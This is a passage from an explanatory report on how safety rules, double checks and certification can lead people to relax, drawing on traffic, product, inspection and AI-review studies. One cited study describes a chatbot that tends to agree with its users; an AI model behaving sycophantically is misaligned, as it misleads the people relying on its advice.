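A strict legal standard can do harm if the test for meeting it is too lenient. Suppose the law sets the adapter's floor at 1, but a product with a true safety of 0.45 passes the required test. The rule then works like a floor of 0.45, which is in the range that backfires.

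Customers normally limit the damage by paying less for a less safe product, which reduces the maker's revenue. But if the certificate gives them false assurance and they pay for a safety of 1 whatever the true safety is, neither company gains by doing more than the test requires. If a true safety of 0.2 is enough to pass, the maker does nothing and the adapter stops at 0.2. The product is then less than half as safe as it was before the law.

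Floors for both companies are less vulnerable to a test that overstates safety. Suppose the test exaggerates the safety of the maker's model and of the finished product by the same factor, and customers still pay for real safety. Then floors of 0.5 and 1 never push true safety below 0.50, however large the exaggeration. The maker still has to do enough that the adapter, out of self-interest, would exceed its own weakened floor anyway.

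Uncertain penalties matter mainly when companies misjudge them. If nobody enforces the adapter's floor of 0.49 and the maker knows this, both companies behave as they would without a rule. If the maker wrongly believes the floor is enforced, it does no safety work, while the adapter ignores the floor and adds its usual 0.25. The product is then half as safe as it would be without the rule.

### Minimum standards and liability

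Another way to make companies do more than a mandated minimum is to hold them liable for the harm they cause. Liability and minimum standards fail for different reasons. A regulator rarely knows how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Companies usually know their own risks better, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make them careful enough, because victims may never sue and a company can't pay out more than it owns. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a model in which, for these reasons, using both is often better than using either alone.

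In his example, companies would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with equal numbers at every level. A company that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10). If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best one requires every company to spend $86.12. If the companies are also liable, each has $80,000 in assets, and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. Liability alone leads all but the least dangerous companies to spend more than that, and the most dangerous spend about $89.

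A full compliance defence would free a company from liability once it had met the standard. Every company would then spend exactly $70. The most dangerous one would be 6.6 times as likely to have an accident, and the average harm would more than quadruple. These are the average costs per company, worked out from Shavell's formula:

| | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 standard, companies liable | $83.3 | $11.4 | $94.7 |
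| $70 standard, full compliance defence | $70.0 | $50.2 | $120.2 |
| $86.12 standard, full compliance defence | $86.1 | $10.0 | $96.1 |

The last row shows that the defence does little harm if the regulator raises the standard to make up for it. Most of the damage comes from giving full protection to companies that meet a standard designed as a bare minimum. If an AI oversight method is immature, the regulator may be unable to raise the standard, because nobody yet has a better method to require.

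The defence also doesn't reduce effort where liability was already too weak to affect it. If Shavell's companies own only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is $86.12 with or without liability, and no company does more than the standard requires. Liability might be similarly weak for an AI accident that caused far more damage than the developer could pay for, or that nobody could trace to its source.

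Liability also can't make companies guard against dangers they don't know about. In an extension of the example, only the regulator knows how serious part of the risk is. If that part is more serious than companies believe, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is less serious, companies are already careful enough, and the best standard is zero.

#### Why standards leave so much out

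Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that regulators would be foolish to try to consider every worthwhile precaution. He is answering a common argument for the compliance defence, that regulators must have done this already, so a company that met their requirements did enough. In one of his examples, a sprinkler system cuts a restaurant's risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and checking that it is there costs $500. An inspector spends $500 on every restaurant, but a court checks only those that burn, so the expected cost per restaurant with sprinklers is 1% of $500, or $5.

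It therefore makes sense for regulators to check a short list of precautions and for courts to consider many more after an accident. A fire code might not mention oily rags in a storage closet, but that doesn't mean the regulator decided they were harmless. Similarly, a law requiring AI review of code would probably not cover whether to delay a release because an engineer was uneasy about it. American courts generally accept compliance as evidence that a company was careful, but they can still find it negligent for not doing more. If compliance were a full defence, the company could ignore the engineer without legal risk.

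#### The case for protecting companies that comply

Courts also make mistakes, and a company that took every sensible precaution may still lose a lawsuit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the fear of such mistakes keeps useful products off the market. This is a serious loss when a product benefits society more than it benefits the company selling it. Their example is a nuclear power plant with a safe design. After an accident, a court might wrongly decide that the plant had needed extra precautions. If a regulator can examine the design first and promise lower damages or none, the company is more likely to build the plant.

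Whether approved companies should be fully protected from liability depends partly on whether the regulator ever approves unsafe designs. If it never does, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would remove liability altogether. If it sometimes does, they would remove liability only where society is better off with the product even when its maker is careless, and otherwise only reduce the damages. They suggest that full protection might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or aircraft.

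Some AI bills offer developers legal protection of this kind. But an oversight method that misses between a quarter and two thirds of faults will approve many unsafe products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning then implies that full protection would make sense only for products that are worth having even if the developer is careless. A program that suggests recipes probably meets that condition, but one that controls a power grid is much less likely to.

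Partial protection from liability preserves more care than one might expect. If the law halved the damages in Shavell's example, the most dangerous company would still spend about $84 on care. Its accident risk would be 1.6 times as high as under full liability, compared with 6.6 times under a full defence.

Legal protection might also make companies more willing to try new safety methods, which can produce records that a victim's lawyer could use against them. This is a good reason to protect companies that adopt a method voluntarily. It is a weaker reason when the law requires the method, although protection might still persuade a company to offer the product at all.

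## Traffic and product data: what happened after safety devices were required

In theory an offset can be almost any size, so only data can show how large it usually is. The longest record comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, dual brakes, a padded dashboard, a windshield that was harder to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, which means the devices should have cut deaths by a sixth.

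### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman (1975) tested how required safety devices affected road deaths, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and a journal article of the same year. Vrolix's (2006) review of the field, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes the method. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to income, the cost of an accident, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and a time trend. He then used the equation to project how many people would have died in later years without the rules.

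About as many people died as the equation projected, an offset of about 100%. Fewer of the dead were in cars and more were pedestrians, and there were more nonfatal accidents. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", the result he said he was most confident in.

The estimated offset depends heavily on the projection. Suppose the equation projects 100 deaths without the rules, and 100 people die with them. The rules seem to have saved no lives, which is an offset of 100%. But if the projection was 10 deaths too low, and 110 people would have died without the rules, then the rules saved 10 of the 18 lives that engineers expected them to save, and the offset is 45%.

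Several critics therefore challenged the equation. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt it, found it unstable and concluded that it was useless for prediction. Some variables were chosen arbitrarily, others were correlated with each other, and important ones were missing. Peltzman's second analysis, which compared places instead of years, disagreed with the first about several important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected his theory that better-protected drivers take more risks to save time that they can spend earning money. Robertson cited data Peltzman had not considered, which supported the view that the standards reduced deaths.

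Crandall and Graham kept Peltzman's general approach but extended the data from 1972 to 1981. They also controlled for car weight and for the shares of traffic made up of trucks, on rural roads and on limited-access highways, and they estimated deaths inside and outside cars separately. The rules seemed to raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but by far less than they reduced deaths among car occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

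Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In the 2016 interview by Peltzman and Strong, he calls the study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory, and he objects to people who think he is against seat belts. He recalls finding that accidents became more frequent but less harmful, so driver deaths did not change. The 1975 article instead reported that the rules saved some people in cars at the expense of pedestrians.

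### Seat-belt laws

Rules in the 1960s required seat belts in cars, but most Americans didn't wear them. Belt use was only 19% in 1985, around the time the first state made it compulsory, and rose to 68% by 1995. States introduced their laws at different times, so researchers could compare death rates in states with a law and states that didn't have one yet.

*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares studies of state seat belt laws with older methods based on crash tests and police reports. The older methods suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%. Studies of state laws, including a 2024 analysis by Anderson, Liang and Sabia with 22 more years of data than its predecessor, put the reduction nearer 10%. Maheshri and Winston think the older methods overstate the reduction because they ignore changes in how people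 drive.

Some of that gap exists simply because a law adds no protection for people who already wore belts or who still don't. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and nobody drives differently, a rise in use from 19% to 68% reduces deaths in cars by 24%, not 45%. A fall of 10% would then mean that more than half of the expected reduction was offset. If the laws caused only half of the rise in use, and fashion or publicity caused the rest, the expected fall is 12% and the offset is about a sixth. People who ignore the law may also be the worst drivers, which would reduce its effect further without any risk compensation.

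Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2%. They find it hard to think of another change in those years that could have hidden a large benefit from belt use, but smartphones are an obvious candidate.

If belted drivers take more risks, more people outside their cars should die. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin found this pattern in Britain, which made seat belts compulsory in January 1983. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause, since something else might have changed at the same time. One way to check is to compare vehicles the law covered with those it did not. Adams did this and found that covered vehicles' share of the pedestrians and cyclists hit had grown. When Shannon and Szatmari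 adjusted for how far each kind of vehicle travelled, part of the increase disappeared. Dulisse then argued that both analyses had included irrelevant data, and estimated the increase in injuries at 7% to 13%.

American results are similar in size but harder to interpret. Evans and Graham studied all 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. Deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists in states where police could enforce the belt law only after stopping a driver for something else. One would expect a law to change habits least in those states, so risk compensation does not easily explain the increase.

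The best evidence that seat belts change driving comes from comparing the same people with and without one. In a Dutch test on real roads, the experimenter asked drivers who never wore belts to put one on. According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and braked later. Vrolix adds that in a follow-up, new belt wearers were still driving faster and closer to the car in front. The test shows that some people compensate, but drivers who never wear belts are an unusual group, and the test did not measure how much riskier driving reduced the number of lives belts saved.

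### Airbags and antilock brakes

Car makers introduced airbags and antilock brakes gradually, so researchers could compare cars with and without them. Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard.

The first airbag studies had unfavorable results. Vrolix describes a study by Hoffer and Millner of 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard equipment. After the change, 16 of the 21 had more injury claims than other cars, and 18 had more collision claims. In a larger study, Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that injury claims rose in two of the four yearly comparisons. They also found that drivers of cars with airbags had started an unusually large share of Virginia's fatal crashes in 1993, and concluded that these drivers were more aggressive.

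Hoffer later changed his position. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* summarizes his 2003 study with Harless, which found that airbag cars had a poor record because of the kind of people who bought them, and found no sign that airbags made anyone drive worse.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006) studied individual drivers and found the opposite pattern among buyers, with safety-conscious people more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. These buyers' caution should have made the equipped cars look safer than the devices alone could make them, yet the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers infer that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. This is stronger evidence than the insurance claims, although failing to detect an effect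 does not prove that the offset was 100%.

Studying taxis avoids much of the bias that arises when drivers choose their own safety equipment. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi fleet whose cars were identical except that some had antilock brakes. Vrolix reports that drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more near-collisions. They also had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the airport road and found that those with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 km/h.

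The overall effect of the brakes is less clear from crash records. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind can be explained without any change in driving, because a following driver with ordinary brakes has trouble avoiding a car that stops quickly. The result for dry roads is more suggestive of riskier driving, since cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car ahead.

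Farmer and colleagues studied General Motors models for which antilock brakes went from unavailable to standard within two model years. The brakes reduced crashes that killed people outside the car but increased those that killed its occupants by 24%, mostly when the car rolled over or left the road. This is the reverse of Peltzman's pattern. Some of these drivers may have been going too fast, but antilock brakes also let a frightened driver keep steering, which makes it easier to steer off the road. When Hertz later included cars whose owners had chosen the brakes as an option, the only statistically significant harm left was an increase in rollovers. Some of that improvement may be because careful drivers were more likely to choose the brakes.

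### Racing

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers offset nearly all of the benefit of safer cars by driving more recklessly. The safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded most when crashes became less likely to kill them.

The Formula One result is unusual because ordinary drivers seem to respond mostly to devices that prevent crashes. A commuter feels better brakes every day but may never see an airbag open. A racing driver has good reason to know how survivable a crash is and wins races by using that knowledge, while a commuter who takes the same risk saves a few minutes. The estimate therefore shows what happens when experts compete under strong pressure and is a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

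### Driver-assistance systems

Newer cars can warn a driver who drifts out of a lane, and some can steer or brake by themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, found that drivers using systems such as cruise control, lane-keeping and automatic braking were nearly twice as likely to be distracted as drivers of less-equipped cars, according to the Washington Examiner's *A counterintuitive way to think about regulation*. Distraction is closer to crowding out than speeding is, because the driver leaves some of the watching to the car.

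The Israeli study of speeding tickets covered 2.6 million cars and three warning-only systems, for lane departures, the distance to the car ahead and nearby pedestrians. Car models with one of these systems received roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without it. The police supplied figures by car model rather than by driver, so the study cannot establish that anyone sped more after getting the system. The link was concentrated in models with many parking tickets, which may attract people who ignore rules.

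Driver-assistance systems can reduce crashes even if they make drivers more distracted, as long as they prevent more crashes than the distraction causes. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2025 study they wrote with a colleague, which relied on manufacturers having added these systems to different versions of the same model at different times. They regard it as credible evidence that even basic systems reduce accidents and deaths. Any added distraction therefore offset only part of the benefit, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing how many accidents the systems would have prevented had drivers stayed as attentive as before.

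### Child-resistant caps

In 1972 the US government required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi reports no downward shift in poisonings from the products with the new caps, and an increase in poisonings from related products without them. He coined the term "lulling effect" for this pattern.

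Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post, quotes Viscusi's figures. Between 1971 and 1980, poisonings from painkillers other than aspirin rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 children under five. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi could not explain 47% of the increase, which began in the year of the rule. He attributed that share to the caps and estimated that they caused 3,500 extra poisonings a year, which the blog wrongly calls deaths. If the rule did not reduce aspirin poisonings and did increase poisonings from other painkillers, it increased painkiller poisonings overall.

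Parents could have contributed in two ways. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. This is neither risk compensation nor false assurance, because those parents may have known that an open bottle was dangerous. Others may have thought a "childproof" bottle was safe to leave within reach, which is the closest thing to false assurance in the traffic and product data. A child-resistant cap slows a child down but does not reliably keep the child out, so parents who took "childproof" literally were relying on protection the cap did not provide.

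Viscusi attributed the increase for other painkillers to the difficulty of being careful about one bottle at a time. A family keeps its medicines together, and once the aspirin seems safe, it moves them all to a lower shelf. He found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products. He thought fully rational choices might conceivably explain such a large effect, but that the caps had more likely lulled parents into carelessness.

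However, he inferred the parents' carelessness from a rise that sales did not explain, and did not observe it directly. He accepts that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. The figures would also have risen if parents had become more likely to report a swallowed tablet.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* reaches a much more favorable conclusion. Agency staff estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 children's lives since the early 1970s, after accounting for changes in consumption and the overall decline in accidental deaths among children. The agency administers the packaging rules, so it had an interest in finding that they worked.

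Both estimates could be right. Viscusi counted poisonings and the agency counted deaths, and a cap that slows a child down may lead the child to swallow three tablets instead of thirty. The agency also looked only at aspirin and prescription medicines, so its figure leaves out any harm from painkillers without the caps. The evidence therefore suggests a lulling effect, but it only weakly supports the claim that the caps did more harm than good.

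### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers, Hedlund proposed a way to predict which measures people will compensate for. As Vrolix explains, he asks whether people notice the measure, whether it affects them physically or mentally, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. If any answer is no, he expects little or no compensation. The answers in this table are rough judgements based on the studies above.

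| Measure | Noticed | Affects the person | Motive | Freedom | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | seldom | only in a crash | moderate | high | disputed, partly explained by who bought them |
| Seat belts | on every trip | slightly | moderate | high | some riskier driving, benefit mostly survives |
| Antilock brakes | at every hard stop | yes | moderate | high | faster and closer driving, little overall gain in several studies |
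| Formula One safety changes | yes | yes | very strong | high | offset of about 100% |
| Child-resistant caps | at every opening | yes, as a nuisance | strong | complete | possible backfire, disputed |

The conditions sort the results fairly well, but it is easy to score a measure correctly when the outcome is already known. Scoring new measures before anyone collects the data would be a better test.

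False assurance fits Hedlund's scheme less well. His second condition includes whether people feel safer, and a label can make them feel safer even if the product has not changed. Parents could respond to the word "childproof" without ever testing the cap, whereas a driver who overestimates new brakes gets at least some corrective feedback from driving.

An AI reviewer that comments on every code change would meet all four conditions. Engineers see its comments, it saves them work, they have deadlines, and few managers can tell how closely the engineers read the code themselves.

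### Changed behaviour or different buyers

Most of these studies compare people who have a device with people who don't, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. In an invented example, each group has 100,000 drivers and the device halves the risk of dying in a crash.

| Group | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average drivers without the device | 1,000 | 20 |
| Average drivers with it, driving as before | 1,000 | 10 |
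| Average drivers with it, taking more risks | 1,500 | 15 |
| Careful drivers with it, driving as before | 700 | 7 |
| Careful drivers with it, taking more risks | 1,000 | 10 |

The second and last rows are identical. Careful drivers who would have had 14 deaths without the device would have had 7 with it if they had stayed careful. If they relax after buying it, they lose 3 of the 7 lives it should have saved, an offset of 43%. A researcher who compares them with average drivers sees no change in crashes and wrongly concludes that nobody compensated. If reckless people buy the device, the same comparison makes it appear to cause crashes that they would have had anyway.

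Police reports make this worse because they only cover crashes. In every row with the device, 1% of crashes are fatal, so a researcher with only crash records would credit the device with halving deaths in all four cases. Maheshri and Winston think this flaw makes such research useless for policy. They go too far, because calculating an offset requires an expected benefit. Crash tests are a reasonable way to estimate the expected benefit for a given kind of crash, even though they cannot measure the actual benefit.

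Laws that require a device from a fixed date avoid the bias that comes from who chooses to buy it, because they apply to careful and reckless people alike. But state totals can't be used to tell whose driving changed, and publicity campaigns and stricter policing often accompany a new law.

Findings about devices people chose also may not apply to devices the law requires. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* argues that people who choose a precaution tend to become more careful in other ways too, while a rule can provoke some people to defy it. It cites a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors also kept further away from others. If choice made them more careful, studies of voluntary devices underestimate how much people relax under a mandate. But cautious people are also more likely to wear a mask voluntarily,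 and they would probably have kept their distance without one.

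## Experiments: how people behave when another check is in place

In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who works with an extra check, so cautious people don't all end up in one group. They also know where every fault is, so they can count the ones people miss.

### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for cracks, scratches and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with a red square around each defect it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed 5 of the last 24 defects.

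Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at about the same area of each picture for about the same time, and both said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues think the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company that only timed its inspectors would not notice that they were missing more defects.

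This is weak evidence. The difference would probably fall just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. The students also signed up either for a study with a robot or for one without, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Even if the students did pay less attention, few extra defects got through, because the robot caught most of what they missed. A student working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects. With the robot and undiminished attention, the same student would have let through 0.8. The actual figure was 1.7, so any loss of attention offset only 5% of the robot's benefit. If the robot had caught only 30% of what people missed, the same loss of attention would have let through 26 defects in every 100, compared with 20 for a student working alone.

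People may relax less, though, when the robot that checks before them performs badly. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek 2024) describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer had been less reliable. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a highly experienced colleague had already inspected the same images of a copper part. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and these participants found as many flaws as others who had heard nothing about the colleague's experience. They apparently judged the colleague by the missed flaws they could see, whereas users of an AI oversight method often can't see what it has missed.

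### Two people checking the same thing

If one inspector finds 70% of faults, a second who is equally good and works independently should find 70% of the rest, leaving 9% undetected. In practice, more than 9% usually get through.

One reason a second inspector can help less than expected is that inspectors tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half the faults are easy and each inspector finds 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each finds 45%. Each inspector finds 70% overall. If all faults were equally hard to find, the two together would miss 9%. Instead, they miss almost none of the easy faults but 30% of the hard ones, or 15% of all faults, even though neither has been careless.

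Inspectors may also try less hard because they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. If the detection rate of each of two inspectors falls from 70% to 60%, they both miss 16% of faults, even if their misses are unrelated.

Cymek ran two experiments to look for social loafing. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E among Fs and visual noise, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. In the second, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. These marks covered every target until the last quarter of the task, when they stopped. The table gives the average number of targets people found out of nine. The last column gives the number expected for a pair if its members' misses were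 unrelated.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair | Pair, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Marks shown, last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Pairs did about as well as the simple multiplication predicts, and far better than one person. The letters appeared at random places in random noise, so they may have varied less in difficulty than real faults do. Inspectors showed no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore have come from first inspectors working harder because a colleague would see their results. The groups of about 20 were small enough that a modest loss of care could have gone unnoticed.

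People seem to loaf more when they are busy. In earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey, participants did three jobs at once, including quality control, in a simulated chemical plant. Second inspectors did much less checking of their own if they saw a reliable colleague's ratings, but not if the ratings were hidden. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both cases.

In an even earlier experiment by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Pairs did no better than one person alone, so the drop in individual performance offset about 100% of the benefit of adding a second person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, the drop disappeared and pairs did better than individuals.

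*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

#### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that this leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that all seven studies in the review that compared the two found fewer errors with a double check. Both conclusions are fair. The results are consistent,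 but the evidence is weak because only two of the seven studies were of good quality. One of the better studies also included cases in which an experienced nurse talked a less experienced one out of acting on a suspected error.

A bigger problem may be that the second check often doesn't really happen. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for health professionals, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses caught none of the 29 errors that they could still have caught when they made the double check. In 14 of those cases, they checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

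These failures would be hard to see from a hospital's records. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check doesn't necessarily mean that two people checked independently. A hospital's records could therefore show full compliance even if the checks added almost no protection. This would give false assurance to a doctor who relied on the record, though it isn't strictly an offset, because the protection was never there.

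### People reviewing AI output

Laws that require a person to oversee an AI system assume that the person will notice its mistakes. In recent experiments, people often didn't.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to make a wrong answer feel obvious. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, compared with having no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, the assistant would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. But it also made people more confident, even when they had made a mistake, which could make them less likely to seek a second opinion.

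In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In a larger study, a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, which suggests that the feedback mattered more. Engineers rarely get feedback that quickly, since a bug may be discovered months after the review.

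The larger study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 Americans to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct each mistake they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag mistakes. A rule that made reviewers justify rejections but not approvals might have the same effect. People who were sceptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors than people who liked it.

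*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that reviewers can fail by following bad advice or by missing a problem that the AI didn't mention. Missed problems matter more when an AI reviews code, because code it doesn't comment on looks safe. The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept wrong answers, but the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot were in a situation closer to reviewing code that the AI hadn't commented on.

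#### Warnings and explanations

Telling people to be sceptical seems to do little. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes four experiments in which a total of 131 people sorted pictures using advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except during a stretch when accuracy fell to 45%. The researchers told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants were not clearly better at resisting wrong advice, and they benefited slightly less from correct advice. Participants reported less trust during the bad stretch, so they had noticed a problem, but their performance still dropped. The warning came only at the start, and the article cites another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

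Warnings can also change what people think of an AI system without much changing how it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

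*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An AI reviewer's finding is easy to check if it points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it crash. If the reviewer finds nothing, the engineer has no specific claim to check and must review the whole change to find out whether the AI was right. Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but loses much of the time the AI was meant to save.

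#### Knowing how often the AI is wrong

In theory, people who know how little a method catches should relax less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for over-reliance, and notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. General experience with AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least once a week relied on it too much in 29.9% of cases, compared with 28.9% for people who used it about once a month.

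The experiment with the copper part suggests that people learn more from seeing mistakes than from a description of the person who made them. A published miss rate might therefore work better if users also saw examples of what the method missed. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and get better at finding real ones. A software company could plant known bugs and tell its engineers afterwards which ones they and the AI missed.

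### Certification marks

An experiment that measures only trust can't establish that a certificate makes people careless. One hospital might trust a certified AI system enough to buy it and still check every result, while another might distrust its system but use it without checking because nobody has time.

Certificates seem to raise trust in some settings. In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a simple label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found stronger effects when the stakes were high, which is where misplaced trust would do most harm. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution.

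Wording may matter less than expected. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and then judge three scenarios. The label did not significantly change how they judged the scenarios, although "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

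One experiment with 644 people comes closer to measuring how careful people are. Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and some learned beforehand that it was certified. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, certification raised average trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected either, and trust depended mostly on how reliable the system had been. When the system was unreliable, certification helped people accept its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI sells AI services and gives only a summary of the experiment, so these details warrant some caution.

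If the summary is right, the false assurance was small and wore off once people saw how the system performed. It might last longer where faults stay hidden. A fall in vigilance before use is also weak evidence of how many errors people would miss.

All of these experiments used labels or descriptions of AI systems. Hearing that the law regulates a product may affect people differently. They might assume that an inspector has tested it, even if the law only requires the company to fill in a form.

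### Paying auditors to tell the truth

A certificate can also be worthless because the person who issues it has a reason not to look for problems. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an environmental audit, but let each factory choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The remaining factories kept the old system.

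Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant of concern, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

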